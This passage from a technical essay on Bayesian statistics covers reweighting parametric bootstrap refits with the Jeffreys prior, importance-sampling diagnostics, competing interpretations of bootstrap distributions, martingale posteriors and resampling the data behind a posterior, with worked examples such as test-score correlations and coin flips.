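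$$D(\theta_1,\theta_2) = 2\,E_{\theta_1}\!\left[\log\frac{f_{\theta_1}}{f_{\theta_2}}\right].$$

The likelihood can then be written as $f_\theta(\hat\theta) = f_{\hat\theta}(\hat\theta)\,e^{-D(\hat\theta,\theta)/2}$. Swapping $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ gives the bootstrap density, and dividing the likelihood by it gives

$$R(\theta) = \frac{f_{\hat\theta}(\hat\theta)}{f_\theta(\theta)}\,e^{\Delta(\theta)}, \qquad \Delta(\theta) = \tfrac12\big[D(\theta,\hat\theta) - D(\hat\theta,\theta)\big].$$

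The fraction compares the heights of two densities, each at its own centre. Wider densities have lower peaks, so with one parameter the fraction is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the estimate at $\theta$. The Jeffreys prior is inversely proportional to the same standard deviation, so the two cancel and leave a weight of about $e^{\Delta(\theta)}$. The same happens with several parameters.

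### Equal and unequal weights

For a normal mean with known variance, the density of an estimate depends only on its distance from the true mean. A true mean of 3 is as likely to give an estimate near 5 as a true mean of 5 is to give an estimate near 3. The likelihood therefore equals the bootstrap density everywhere, so $R$ is always 1, and with a flat prior every refit gets the same weight.

Skewness breaks this symmetry. Suppose ten waiting times from an exponential distribution average 10 minutes. The scatter of such averages is proportional to the true mean, so the density at an average of 10 when the true mean is 20 is 6.2 times the density at an average of 20 when the true mean is 10. Under the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to $1/\theta$ here, a refit of 20 minutes gets 3.1 times the weight of a refit of 10, and a refit of 5 gets 0.32 times the weight of a refit of 10.

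Efron shows that, with one parameter, $\Delta \approx \gamma Z^3/6$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness of the refits and $Z$ is the distance from $\hat\theta$ in bootstrap standard deviations. Because $\Delta$ is cubic in $Z$, the weights barely change the centre of the distribution and act mainly on its tails. To first order, they double the distribution's skewness, which agrees with Hjort's comparison of resampling with an exact posterior. Both the skewness and the correction shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

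### The correlation between two test scores

Efron's first example uses the scores of 22 students on two tests, one in mechanics and one in vectors. The sample correlation is 0.498. He fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution, simulated 10,000 sets of 22 students from it, and computed the correlation in each set. The formula for the density of a sample correlation contains an integral that does not change when $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ swap places. It therefore cancels, leaving

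$$R(\theta) = \left(\frac{1-\theta^2}{1-\hat\theta^2}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The Jeffreys prior for a correlation is $1/(1-\theta^2)$, so the final weight is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, which is 0.98 for a refitted correlation of 0.2 and 0.6 for one of 0.8. Lower correlations therefore get more weight, and the mean falls from 0.490 for the unweighted refits to 0.473 for the posterior.

| Method | 95% limits for the correlation |
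|---|---|
| Unweighted refits | 0.109 to 0.761 |
| Refits weighted with the Jeffreys prior | 0.095 to 0.748 |
| Exact confidence method | 0.093 to 0.741 |

The unweighted limits come from Efron's slides for *Bayesian Inference and the Parametric Bootstrap*. The exact method finds the true correlation at which an estimate of 0.498 or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and the one at which an estimate of 0.498 or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. These limits agree closely with those from the weighted refits, so the Jeffreys credible interval should have nearly correct coverage here.

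Efron also gives a formula for how far the weights shift the mean of any quantity. The shift, measured in bootstrap standard deviations, equals the quantity's correlation with the weights times the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). That coefficient is 0.108 in this example, so no quantity's mean can shift by more than about a tenth of its bootstrap standard deviation.

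### The eigenvalue ratio

The agreement does not hold for another feature of the same scores. The two sets of scores form an elongated cloud when plotted against each other, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$ of their covariance matrix are the variances along its long and short axes. The long axis's share of the total variance, $\lambda_1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, is estimated to be 0.793.

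The model's five parameters are two means, two variances and a covariance. Weighting 10,000 refits with the Jeffreys prior gave 95% limits of 0.650 to 0.908. Efron had no exact confidence method for comparison, so he used BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), a bootstrap method known for accurate coverage. Its limits were 0.598 to 0.890.

The two intervals differ because the estimated ratio is biased upward. The long axis of a sample is whichever direction happens to vary most, so chance inflates its variance. Even a round source, with a true ratio of 0.5, produces sample ratios above 0.5. The refits have the same bias, and about 59% of them exceed 0.793. BCa corrects for this by giving more weight to low refits. The Jeffreys weights hardly vary with the ratio, so the posterior stays close to the unweighted refits, with a mean of 0.799.

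The weighting computed the Jeffreys posterior accurately, so the problem is the prior. A default prior can look neutral across all the parameters of a model and still strongly favour some values of a single quantity. For a fixed total variance, the Jeffreys prior gives the ratio $u$ a density proportional to $(2u-1)/(u^2(1-u)^2)$, which is zero at 0.5 and almost seven times as high at 0.8 as at 0.6.

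Efron got essentially the same results with the Jeffreys prior and the inverse Wishart prior, another common default for covariance matrices. In *Bayesian Analysis of the Covariance Matrix of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, Berger, Sun and Song note the criticism that both priors "force eigenvalues apart". They propose priors that avoid this, which seemed to perform considerably better in their comparisons.

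The Jeffreys posterior and BCa can agree even in a five-parameter model. Efron also fitted such a model to test scores for 6,033 genes and estimated the share of false positives among genes scoring above 3. Both methods gave limits of 0.154 to 0.241. A default prior therefore needs checking separately for each quantity of interest.

### When a few refits carry most of the weight

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when few refits land where the posterior has most of its probability. Those few then get very large weights and dominate every average. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

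$$\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which equals the number of refits when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single refit has all the weight. For the 10,000 correlation refits it is about 9,900.

A strong prior can quickly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the refits and the posterior are both normal with the same width. If their centres are one standard deviation apart, 10,000 refits are equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted draws. That number falls to about 180 at two standard deviations and about one at three.

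Having many parameters has a similar effect, because small imbalances in the weights multiply across parameters. If each parameter independently multiplies the weight by a factor with a coefficient of variation of 0.3, 10,000 refits give an effective sample size of about 9,200 with one parameter, 130 with 50 and two with 100. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) warns that in high dimensions a few draws can dominate even when the weights have an upper limit.

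Vehtari and colleagues' diagnostic fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The estimated shape, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the upper tail is, and values above 0.5 suggest that the weights have infinite variance. They also replace the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted distribution. They found the resulting estimates reliable for $\hat k$ up to about 0.7, or slightly less with fewer than about 2,000 draws. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analysing gravitational-wave observations, advises care when $\hat k$ is between 0.5 and 0.7.

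Efron suggests capping the largest weight, or replacing the refits with draws from a normal distribution with the same mean but a wider spread. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) points out that reweighting posterior draws to imitate a resample has the same problem.

If the refits never reach a region, the weights won't show that it is missing. After ten heads in ten flips, for example, every refit equals 1, so all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yet weighting cannot move the mean from 1 to the posterior mean of 0.917.

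### Objections and replies

Newton and Raftery had already proposed importance weights for correcting the weighted likelihood bootstrap. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery*, Andrew Gelman found their accuracy tricky to judge, but suggested that draws with very uneven weights could still serve as starting points for a Markov chain. Other discussants fitted a six-parameter model to 33 observations and found that the bootstrap's weights were concentrated on far fewer draws than those from a Markov chain method. The bootstrap took 220 minutes and the Markov chain took 40.

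Diagnostics such as $\hat k$ now partly address Gelman's concern. Another discussant, A. P. Grieve, pointed out that when the weighted likelihood bootstrap estimates a mean in an exponential family, its draws depend only on the data, even though different models can give posteriors with very different shapes. Efron's parametric bootstrap avoids this problem because it simulates data from the fitted model, so the distribution of its refits changes with the model.

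The statistician Christian Robert (Xi'an) criticized Efron's method in *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap*, a blog post with the same title as Efron's paper. He argued that simulating from a single fitted value ignores the uncertainty about that value. The bootstrap distribution may then have lighter tails than the posterior, which can give the weights infinite variance.

This does happen in the waiting-time example, however many waiting times there are. For long waits, the bootstrap density falls exponentially while the posterior density falls only as a power of $\theta$. The posterior's heavier tails come from the likelihood here, although Robert attributes them to the prior. The objection does not apply in the correlation example, because $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ never exceeds 1.

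The estimates can still be useful when the variance is infinite. Xi'an reports in *importance sampling with infinite variance* that Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed the number of draws required is roughly the exponential of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the draws. For ten waiting times and the Jeffreys prior, this divergence is only 0.09, so a moderate number of refits should estimate typical averages well. The upper end of the posterior is harder to estimate because only about 0.3% of the refits fall above its 97.5% point.

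Robert also pointed out that the weights require formulas for both the likelihood and the estimator's density. Models simple enough to have both are usually easy to analyse with ordinary Bayesian methods. Efron accepts that the method suits a "comparatively limited set of cases". His wider normal distribution removes the need for the estimator's density, but the method is then ordinary importance sampling, with the bootstrap used only to choose the normal distribution. The practical advantages are that the draws are independent and an analyst can try several priors on the same refits.

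For the eigenvalue ratio, Efron proposed a prior that makes the credible limits equal the BCa limits. Robert replied that this is not a prior in the Bayesian sense, because it seems to depend on the data, and that each quantity would need a different one. He also argued that accurate coverage is not the justification for the Jeffreys prior. If so, the eigenvalue example does not count against the Jeffreys posterior. But analysts often choose the Jeffreys prior because they have no real prior knowledge, which gives them little reason to accept its strong preference for unequal eigenvalues.

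### How many refits are enough

Because the refits are independent, the simulation error of a weighted average $\hat t$ has a simple approximate formula:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2\,(t_i-\hat t)^2}}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

With 10,000 refits, Efron's estimate of the posterior mean of the eigenvalue ratio had an error of about 0.2%, and he called that many refits "definitely excessive". The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$ for $B$ refits, so 400 refits would give an error of about 1%. In the gene example, 4,000 refits gave an error of 0.19%.

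Estimating the ends of an interval takes more refits than estimating a posterior mean, as it does with unweighted refits. Even with equal weights, only about 250 of 10,000 refits lie above the 97.5% point, so the estimated probability of that upper tail has a relative error of about 6%. With 400 refits, the error is about 31%. Ten thousand refits may therefore be excessive for a posterior mean but reasonable for a 95% interval.

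## What a bootstrap distribution can be taken to say about the parameters

Most people who run a bootstrap stop at the unweighted refits. Statisticians have defended at least four descriptions of these refits: a measure of the estimate's stability, a confidence distribution, an exact posterior for a model with fewer assumptions, and a simulation of data that nobody has collected yet. The Bayesian descriptions have become more popular, and Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) trace how the bootstrap developed into a "Bayesian computational tool". Each description justifies different statements about $\theta$, although the refits can look much the same under all four.

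### A measure of stability

On the most cautious interpretation, the refits measure only how stable the estimate is. On this view $\theta$ is a fixed number, and only the estimate has a distribution. Measuring stability was the bootstrap's original purpose. Efron recalls in *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap* that his first thoughts centred on estimating variance and bias.

Intervals based on this idea can have guaranteed coverage without a prior. Liu and Wasserman (2014), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who computes a 95% confidence interval for a new parameter in each new problem. In the long run, at least 95% of the intervals contain their parameters, whatever the true values are. Credible intervals have this guarantee only on average over the prior, which is why the Beta(50,50) prior led to 76% coverage for a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.7$.

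The usual objection is that a bootstrap distribution describes the stability of an estimate, which isn't what people want to know. A company deciding whether to sell a drug wants to know how likely the drug is to work. A defender can correctly reply that such a probability requires a prior, which resampling alone can't supply, but this leaves the company to supply the prior informally.

### A confidence distribution

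A confidence distribution is a distribution over parameter values, computed from the data, whose percentiles are confidence limits. Its 2.5% and 97.5% points enclose the true value in 95% of repeated datasets, its 5% and 95% points do so in 90%, and so on for every level. In his work on bootstrap intervals, Efron aims to construct such distributions. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman go further in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and call the bootstrap distribution a "poor man's" Bayes posterior, because it approximates a posterior under a weak prior without anyone having to specify the prior.

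For a normal mean with known variance, the parametric bootstrap distribution is exactly both a confidence distribution and the posterior under a flat prior. When estimates are skewed, the bootstrap distribution needs a correction. For the ten exponential waiting times, which average 10 minutes, the middle 95% of parametric refits runs from 4.8 to 17.1 minutes. Intervals built this way have 92.3% coverage, and nearly all the misses are true means above the upper limit. The middle 95% of the exact confidence distribution runs from 5.9 to 20.9 minutes, and intervals built from it have 95% coverage. This confidence distribution is also the posterior under the Jeffreys prior.

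Treating a confidence distribution as an ordinary probability distribution can lead to errors. Suppose 100 unknown quantities all equal 1, and each is measured once with a standard deviation of 1. For each quantity, a normal curve centred on its measurement is an exact confidence distribution. The true sum of squares is 100. Measurement noise raises the sum of the squared measurements to about 200, and resampling adds the same amount of noise again, so the squared refits add up to about 300. The middle 95% of these resampled sums runs from roughly 240 to 365, and an interval built this way almost never contains the true value of 100.

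A flat prior gives the same bad answer, so the problem is not specific to resampling. The remedy is to build a separate confidence distribution for each quantity of interest, as BCa does for the eigenvalue ratio. This preserves coverage, but it means that no single set of refits can be used for every question about the parameters.

### The likelihood principle

Some statisticians object to any method that averages over datasets that did not occur. Their objection rests on the likelihood principle, under which two results carry the same evidence about $\theta$ if their likelihood functions are proportional.

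Suppose one person plans to flip a coin ten times and gets seven heads. Another plans to flip until the third tail, which arrives on the tenth flip. The probabilities of the two results are

$$120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 36\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3.$$

The constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so with a uniform prior both people have the posterior Beta(8,4). But their sampling distributions differ. If $\theta$ is 0.7, the share of heads across repeats has a standard deviation of 0.145 under the first plan and 0.189 under the second. A fair coin would produce at least seven heads 17% of the time under the first plan and 9% under the second. A bootstrap that estimates the sampling distribution has to copy the stopping rule, so the two people would report different standard errors from the same ten flips.

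*Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* describes a simulation, first published by Rubin in 1984, that shows how a posterior avoids this. The simulation draws a value of $\theta$ from the prior, generates a dataset from it, and keeps the value only if the generated data match the real data. For the coin and a uniform prior, one simulation in eleven gives seven heads in ten, and the retained values of $\theta$ follow Beta(8,4). A bootstrap instead uses all of its simulated datasets, whether or not they match the real data.

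In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two weaker principles that many statisticians accept. Under sufficiency, two datasets carry the same evidence about $\theta$ if they share the value of a statistic that captures all the information about $\theta$. Under conditionality, if chance determines which experiment is run, only the one that was run matters. For example, suppose a coin toss selects one of two instruments, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Over both outcomes of the toss, the error has a standard deviation of 7.1, but hardly anyone who knew that the more precise instrument was used would report 7.1.

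The derivation is still in dispute. Mayo (2013) argues that it is invalid. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of “On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle”*, replies that her refutation fails because she interprets conditionality differently from Birnbaum. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum’s theorem* (2017) reviews this exchange and reports that articles on the subject have never stopped appearing. Birnbaum came to reject the likelihood principle. In a passage that Mayo quotes, he pointed out that it conflicts even with the standard error of an estimate, which is what people mainly use the bootstrap to compute.

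A frequentist can take a middle position by accepting the point about the two instruments and averaging only over measurements from the precise one, while still caring about stopping rules. Many Bayesians don't fully obey the principle either. The Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule, and leads to a Beta(7.5, 3.5) posterior for the person who planned ten flips but a Beta(7.5, 3) posterior for the person who waited for the third tail.

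The principle also requires a likelihood that everyone accepts. Its argument against describing beliefs about $\theta$ with a sampling distribution is strong when the model is sound, but much weaker when the model is doubtful, which is when the bootstrap is most useful.

### An exact posterior for the distribution of the data

Refits with continuous random weights have a Bayesian interpretation that doesn't average over alternative datasets. Lyddon and colleagues treat the whole distribution of the data, $F$, as the unknown, and define the parameter as the value that minimises the average loss under it:

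$$\theta(F) = \arg\min_\theta \int l(\theta,x)\,dF(x).$$

Every belief about $F$ then implies a belief about $\theta$. Under Rubin's prior, each set of Dirichlet weights is a draw of $F$ from its posterior, and the weighted refit computes $\theta(F)$ for that draw. The refits are therefore exact posterior draws at any sample size, even if the parametric model is wrong. Refits with Efron's whole-number weights are only approximate posterior draws.

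When the model assumed the wrong variance, the weighted refits and the ordinary posterior had different widths because the posterior represents the beliefs of someone certain of that variance, while the refits represent those of someone who knows almost nothing about the distribution of the data.

One objection is that the parameter now summarises a population and need not describe how the data arise. Suppose $y = x^2$ exactly and the model is a straight line. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1, while inputs uniform between 1 and 2 give a best slope of 3. A narrow posterior around 1 would be correct for the first population but would give poor predictions for the second. Holmes and Walker consider it "perfectly valid" to be uncertain about what a model's fit would be with unlimited data, without believing that the model generated the data. That is reasonable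 as long as the analyst wants to know this summary.

Rubin's own, more basic objection is that the method gives zero probability to every value missing from the sample. *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* quotes his remark that Efron's bootstrap makes the same assumption.

The assumption is most harmful in small samples and in the tails. In *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, Yung, Lee and Fong (2025) drew seven points from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 10.8. The Bayesian bootstrap put most of the posterior for that percentile on a single data point near 10. This follows from the weights, which make the largest of seven observations the weighted 95th percentile in about 74% of draws. No draw of the percentile can exceed that observation. The posterior for the median was mostly on three data points,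 because the weights give the three middle observations a combined 78% of the probability.

Hjort proposed replacing Rubin's limiting prior with a proper Dirichlet process prior. The analyst chooses a best guess $F_0$ for the distribution of the data and a number $a$, the number of observations the guess is worth. The exact posterior is usually hard to simulate, so Hjort approximates it by drawing $n + a$ points from a mixture,

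$$\frac{a}{a+n}F_0 + \frac{n}{a+n}F_n,$$

where $F_n$ puts probability $1/n$ on each observed point, and then refitting. With seven observations on a continuous scale and $a = 3$, each of the ten draws has a 30% chance of coming from $F_0$. About 97% of resamples therefore contain at least one value that nobody observed.

The method also produces spread for ten heads in ten flips, where ordinary refits have none. If $F_0$ is a fair coin and $a = 2$, the exact posterior is Beta(11,1), the same as under the uniform prior. Hjort's resamples are sets of twelve flips with an 11/12 chance of heads. Their share of heads has the same mean as that posterior and nearly the same standard deviation, 0.080 compared with 0.077. Muliere and Secchi's *Bayesian Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Bootstrap Techniques* also develops a resampling plan that includes prior opinion and allows unobserved values.

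However, the analyst must now choose $F_0$ and $a$. This is manageable for one measurement, but for records with dozens of related variables, writing down a believable $F_0$ may be as hard as building the parametric model that the method was meant to avoid.

### Uncertainty about data not yet seen

Fong and colleagues attribute uncertainty about a parameter to missing data, because anyone with the complete population could compute the parameter. Their method, predictive resampling, simulates the unobserved part of the population.

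1. Choose a predictive rule, which turns any dataset into a probability distribution for the next data point.
2. Draw a point from the prediction based on the observed data, and add it to the dataset.
3. Update the prediction, draw another point, and continue until the dataset is very large.
4. Compute the parameter from the completed dataset.
5. Return to the observed data and repeat.

The resulting parameter values approximate the martingale posterior. If the predictive rule comes from a prior and a likelihood, the martingale posterior is the usual Bayesian posterior, by a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and a standard normal prior. The posterior mean is 1.84. They repeatedly simulated another 1,000 points and recorded the final posterior mean each time. The distribution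 of these means was very close to the exact posterior.

The Bayesian bootstrap is the special case in which the next point is equally likely to be any of the points so far, including the simulated ones. Seven heads and three tails can be represented by an urn of ten marked balls, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same kind. After the first draw, the share of heads is 8/11 with probability 0.7 or 7/11 with probability 0.3. Later draws change the share less and less, and it settles at a limit. The limit varies between runs and follows Beta(7,3), exactly the distribution that random weights give. Starting the urn with eight heads and four tails gives Beta(8,4), the posterior under the uniform prior.

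Efron's bootstrap draws ten balls from the same urn without adding any, and computes the share of heads in those ten. Predictive resampling keeps the original flips and simulates where the share would end up as more are added. Holmes and Walker therefore regard each share it produces as a potentially true value of the parameter.

The same approach works with a parametric model and no prior. To estimate a normal mean with known variance $\sigma^2$, Holmes and Walker simulate each new point from the model at the current sample mean, then update the mean. With ten observations the final variance is

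$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{11^2}+\frac{1}{12^2}+\cdots\right) = 0.095\,\sigma^2,$$

close to the $0.1\,\sigma^2$ that a flat prior gives.

Predictive resampling also works for finite populations. Suppose an inspector has tested ten of a factory's 20 machines and found seven working. Drawing ten more balls from the urn, one for each untested machine, gives a standard deviation of 0.098 for the share of working machines, compared with 0.138 for an unlimited population. If the inspector had tested all 20, the standard deviation would be zero.

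But not all uncertainty comes from missing data. In the model $y = a + b + \text{noise}$, even unlimited data would determine only the sum of $a$ and $b$, not their difference. Doob's theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the parameter be identifiable from the data. Similarly, if an instrument always reads two units too high, more readings would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

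The result also depends on the predictive rule. Fong and colleagues argue that choosing this rule is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood, and that predictions are about things people can observe. A poor rule can still produce intervals that are too narrow, and martingale posteriors sometimes have low coverage.

### The martingale condition

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Fong and colleagues require this of the predictions. If $P_i(y)$ is the predicted probability that the next point is at most $y$, given $i$ points, then

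$$E[P_{i+1}(y) \mid y_{1:i}] = P_i(y).$$

The urn satisfies this condition, since $0.7 \times 8/11 + 0.3 \times 7/11 = 0.7$. The condition ensures that the predictions converge as simulated data accumulate, so the parameter can be computed from their limit. It also ensures that the predictions don't drift on average. Simulated points contain no new information about the world, so they should add spread without moving the centre.

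Many reasonable predictive rules break the condition. For example, a rule might place a small bell curve with variance $h^2$ around every point, to allow for values between the observed ones. Each simulated point is then an earlier point plus some noise, and it gets a bell curve of its own. Given the original $n$ points, the variance of successive simulated points rises by $h^2/(n+1)$, then $h^2/(n+2)$, and so on, and these increases add up without limit. If the bell curves for later points are narrow enough, the total increase stays finite and the simulation can still settle.

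Battiston and Cappello (2026) turn this idea into a general condition in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*. At each step they compare the predicted distribution of the next point with that of the point after it. A martingale rule makes the two identical. They let the two probabilities of any event differ by up to $\xi_n$, provided the expected sum of all the $\xi_n$ is finite. The predictions still converge, and the order of the simulated points no longer matters far enough along. They show that the condition covers kernel estimates, which use bell curves of this kind, as well as an online version of random forests and, under further conditions, the parametric method of Holmes and Walker.

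Under the relaxed condition, the average final prediction can differ from the starting one by as much as the expected sum of the remaining $\xi_n$, so even a finite sum may leave a noticeable bias in a small sample. Battiston and Cappello also cannot yet say in general what the limiting model is like, including whether it has a smooth density.

Yung and colleagues relax the condition differently. Their rule mixes a parametric model with the observed values, giving the model weight $c/(c+i)$ after $i$ points. The rule can therefore draw values that are not in the data, but does so less often as the sample grows. Neither the predictions nor the model's parameters form a martingale. However, if the model has $p$ parameters, chosen so that its first $p$ moments (such as the mean and mean square) match those of the data, then those moments form a martingale. Under mild conditions, that is enough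 for the parameters to converge.

### Beliefs and decisions

Even a distribution called a posterior may not express beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) distinguish belief posteriors, which come from conditioning a joint probability model on the data, from decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing an action at random after seeing the data.

They apply the distinction to loss-based posteriors, which replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss multiplied by a scale $w$. Such a distribution is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that depends only on the data. The loss of a support vector machine does not meet this condition. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a score $m$, the loss is $\max(0, 1 - ym)$. If $e^{-\text{loss}}$ gave the probabilities of the two labels, its values for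 the two labels would have the same sum at every score. The sum is 0.74 when $m = 0$ and 1.14 when $m = 1$, and no choice of $w$ or of a fixed factor for each label makes it the same at every score.

A decision posterior has spread because its rule penalises departures from a baseline distribution as well as expected loss, with $w$ controlling the trade-off. Minimising expected loss alone would put all the probability on the best value of $\theta$. Calibrating $w$ against the bootstrap makes the spread resemble sampling variability, but it doesn't turn the result into a statement of belief.

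In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argued that this kind of update is a valid way to revise beliefs. Their main requirement is that the result be the same whether the data arrive together or one at a time, and they show that this leads to the exponential form. McAlinn and Takanashi accept the form but regard this consistency as a weaker property than conditioning on a model.

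The disagreement matters when comparing models. Bayesians often compare them by the posterior's normalising constant, which for a belief posterior is the probability of the data under the model. Adding to the loss a term that depends only on the data leaves the loss-based posterior unchanged but can multiply this constant by any amount. Two analysts with identical posteriors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model the data support. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' predictions for new data instead.

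Weighted refits with the same loss are easier to justify as an expression of belief. In Lyddon and colleagues' construction, the loss only defines the quantity of interest, and the probabilities come from the posterior for $F$. By McAlinn and Takanashi's definition, the refits form a belief posterior only for someone who accepts Rubin's prior.

### What an analyst can report

Suppose that 97% of the refits of a regression have a positive slope. The table gives a defensible statement under each description.

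| Description of the refits | What the 97% means | What the statement relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of stability | About 97% of estimates from similar datasets would be positive, if the source resembled the sample | Resampling that copies how the data arose |
| Confidence distribution | A one-sided test of a zero slope has a p-value of about 0.03 | Accurate coverage for this particular slope |
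| Posterior for the data distribution | The best-fitting line for the population slopes upward with probability 0.97 | A prior on the data distribution, and random weights that match it |
| Simulation of unseen data | A line fitted to the complete data would slope upward with probability 0.97 | A predictive rule that the analyst is willing to defend |

The choice of interpretation matters most when the distribution will be used to make a decision. A firm that sets a price by averaging its profit over possible slopes needs probabilities for the slope itself. It can treat the refits as a posterior for the data distribution or as a simulation of unseen data, provided it accepts the corresponding prior or predictive rule. Averaging over a confidence distribution has no such justification, and the example of the 100 squared quantities shows that the result can be badly wrong. For an interval published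 for readers with different priors, coverage is the more useful property, and a corrected method such as BCa is usually better than the raw percentiles.

For a loss-based posterior, McAlinn and Takanashi recommend reporting the loss and its units, the value of $w$ and how the analyst chose it, and whether the distribution represents beliefs or a decision rule.

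## Resampling the data behind a posterior

For a point estimate, resampling shows how much the estimate would change with different data, whether the model's uncertainty estimate is right, and which data points most affect the result. For example, Clyde and Lee, in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap*, describe data on drug uptake in rat livers in which one rat that received a large dose for its weight caused a regression to reject a hypothesis the experimenters believed.

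An analyst whose answer is a posterior wants to know the same things, but each refit now returns a whole distribution.

### Choosing a summary and recomputing it

The analyst first has to choose a number to compute from each resample, such as the posterior mean or the probability of some event. For seven heads in ten coin flips and a uniform prior, the spread of the posterior mean across resamples is slightly smaller than the spread of the original posterior. The probability that the coin favours heads looks much less stable. It is 0.887 for the original flips, but the middle 95% of resamples range from 0.27 (four heads) to 0.9995 (ten heads).

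The choice of posterior summary also affects which data points appear influential. In a normal model with unknown variance, two outliers at equal distances on either side of the centre leave the posterior mean unchanged but widen the posterior. An analyst who tracks only the mean will miss them. The safest approach is to track both the quantity that a decision depends on and the posterior's width.

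Unless the posterior has a formula, every resample needs its own Markov chain Monte Carlo run and a convergence check. The runs also add simulation noise. If a run is equivalent to $r$ independent draws, the computed posterior mean has extra variance equal to the posterior variance divided by $r$. When the resampling and posterior variances are similar, this noise inflates the estimated resampling variance by about 10% for $r = 10$ and about 0.1% for $r = 1{,}000$.

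Clyde and Lee point out that a resample can repeat so many points that too few distinct ones remain to define a regression, a standard deviation or a correlation, and that continuous weights avoid this. A proper prior also keeps a regression's posterior well defined. But in some models, exact ties between repeated points are misleading evidence.

Some models sort measurements into clusters, each with its own mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. If a cluster contains only $k$ copies of one value, integrating over the cluster's mean leaves a likelihood proportional to $\sigma^{1-k}$ for small $\sigma$. This is constant for one copy, but for two it is $1/\sigma$, whose integral down to zero is infinite. Under a prior that is flat near $\sigma = 0$, the original data can therefore have a proper posterior while almost every resample has none.

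A prior density that falls quickly to zero as $\sigma$ shrinks solves the problem. Continuous weights do not help, because a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies of a data point, and about 14% of exponential weights exceed 2.

### Counting limited data twice

A posterior is wide partly because the data are limited, and resampling the data measures the effect of the same limitation. When the model is correct and the sample is large, the posterior means computed from resampled datasets have the same spread as the posterior, so adding the two variances counts the same uncertainty twice.

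The coin's posterior probability of 0.887 already accounts for having only ten flips. The range from 0.27 to nearly 1 describes how much that probability would vary among people who each had their own ten flips, so it is not an error bar on 0.887. An analyst can check a posterior by comparing its spread with the spread from resampling. Adding the two makes sense only as a deliberate safety margin.

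### Choosing the exchangeable unit

The exchangeable unit is whatever the analyst resamples as a whole, such as a measurement, a person or a site. In models with group effects, the choice of unit determines which variance the resampling estimates.

Suppose researchers take ten measurements at each of ten sites to estimate an average over all possible sites. The sites' true levels have variance 1, and so do the measurements within a site. If the researchers returned to the same sites, their estimate would vary only because of measurement noise, with variance $1/100$ and standard deviation 0.1. If they chose new sites, the variance would be $1/10 + 1/100$ and the standard deviation 0.33. Giordano and Broderick call the first variance conditional and the second marginal.

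Resampling measurements within each site estimates the conditional variance, while resampling whole sites estimates the marginal variance. A correct model with site effects and a flat prior on the average has a posterior standard deviation of 0.33. Someone who resampled only the measurements could wrongly conclude that this posterior was three times too wide.

When whole groups, such as measurement sites, are resampled, each copy of a group needs its own label. Otherwise the model fits two copies of a site as one site with twice as many measurements, which makes the posterior for that site's level too narrow.

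In their study of 181 bats, Giordano and Broderick resample each bat's complete record over 19 surveys as one unit. This shows how the estimated survival rate would vary with other bats in the same periods, but not how it would vary in other years. Their election example uses 361 national polls from the 2016 US presidential race. Resampling whole polls allows for dependence between respondents in the same poll, but holds the biases of the 44 polling organisations fixed.

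The posterior variance of the predicted national vote was more than ten times the resampling variance. The posterior also included uncertainty about the pollsters' biases and changes in opinion over time, so this difference does not show that it was too wide. Giordano and Broderick conclude that more polls of the same kind would have done little to narrow the posterior.

The choice of resampling unit can change a conclusion. Giordano and Broderick also analysed how well pilots, divided into five groups by training and experience, recovered from eight emergency scenarios. They compared the variation between scenarios with the variation between groups. The posterior interval for the difference between the two included zero, but the interval from resampling with the scenarios and groups held fixed did not.

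It is unclear which unit is resampled in this example. The paper describes resampling 40 pilots, but it also defines each response as a group's success rate in one scenario, and five groups times eight scenarios gives 40 responses. Resampling those responses would sometimes omit a combination of group and scenario, which is not equivalent to testing new pilots.

Group effects can also make the bootstrap itself inaccurate. If a dataset grows by adding new groups, each group still has little data, so the posterior for its effect never becomes narrow. In simulated counts with an average of one observation per group, Giordano and Broderick found that the bootstrap variance of the overall level was still slightly biased in large datasets.

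### The bagged posterior

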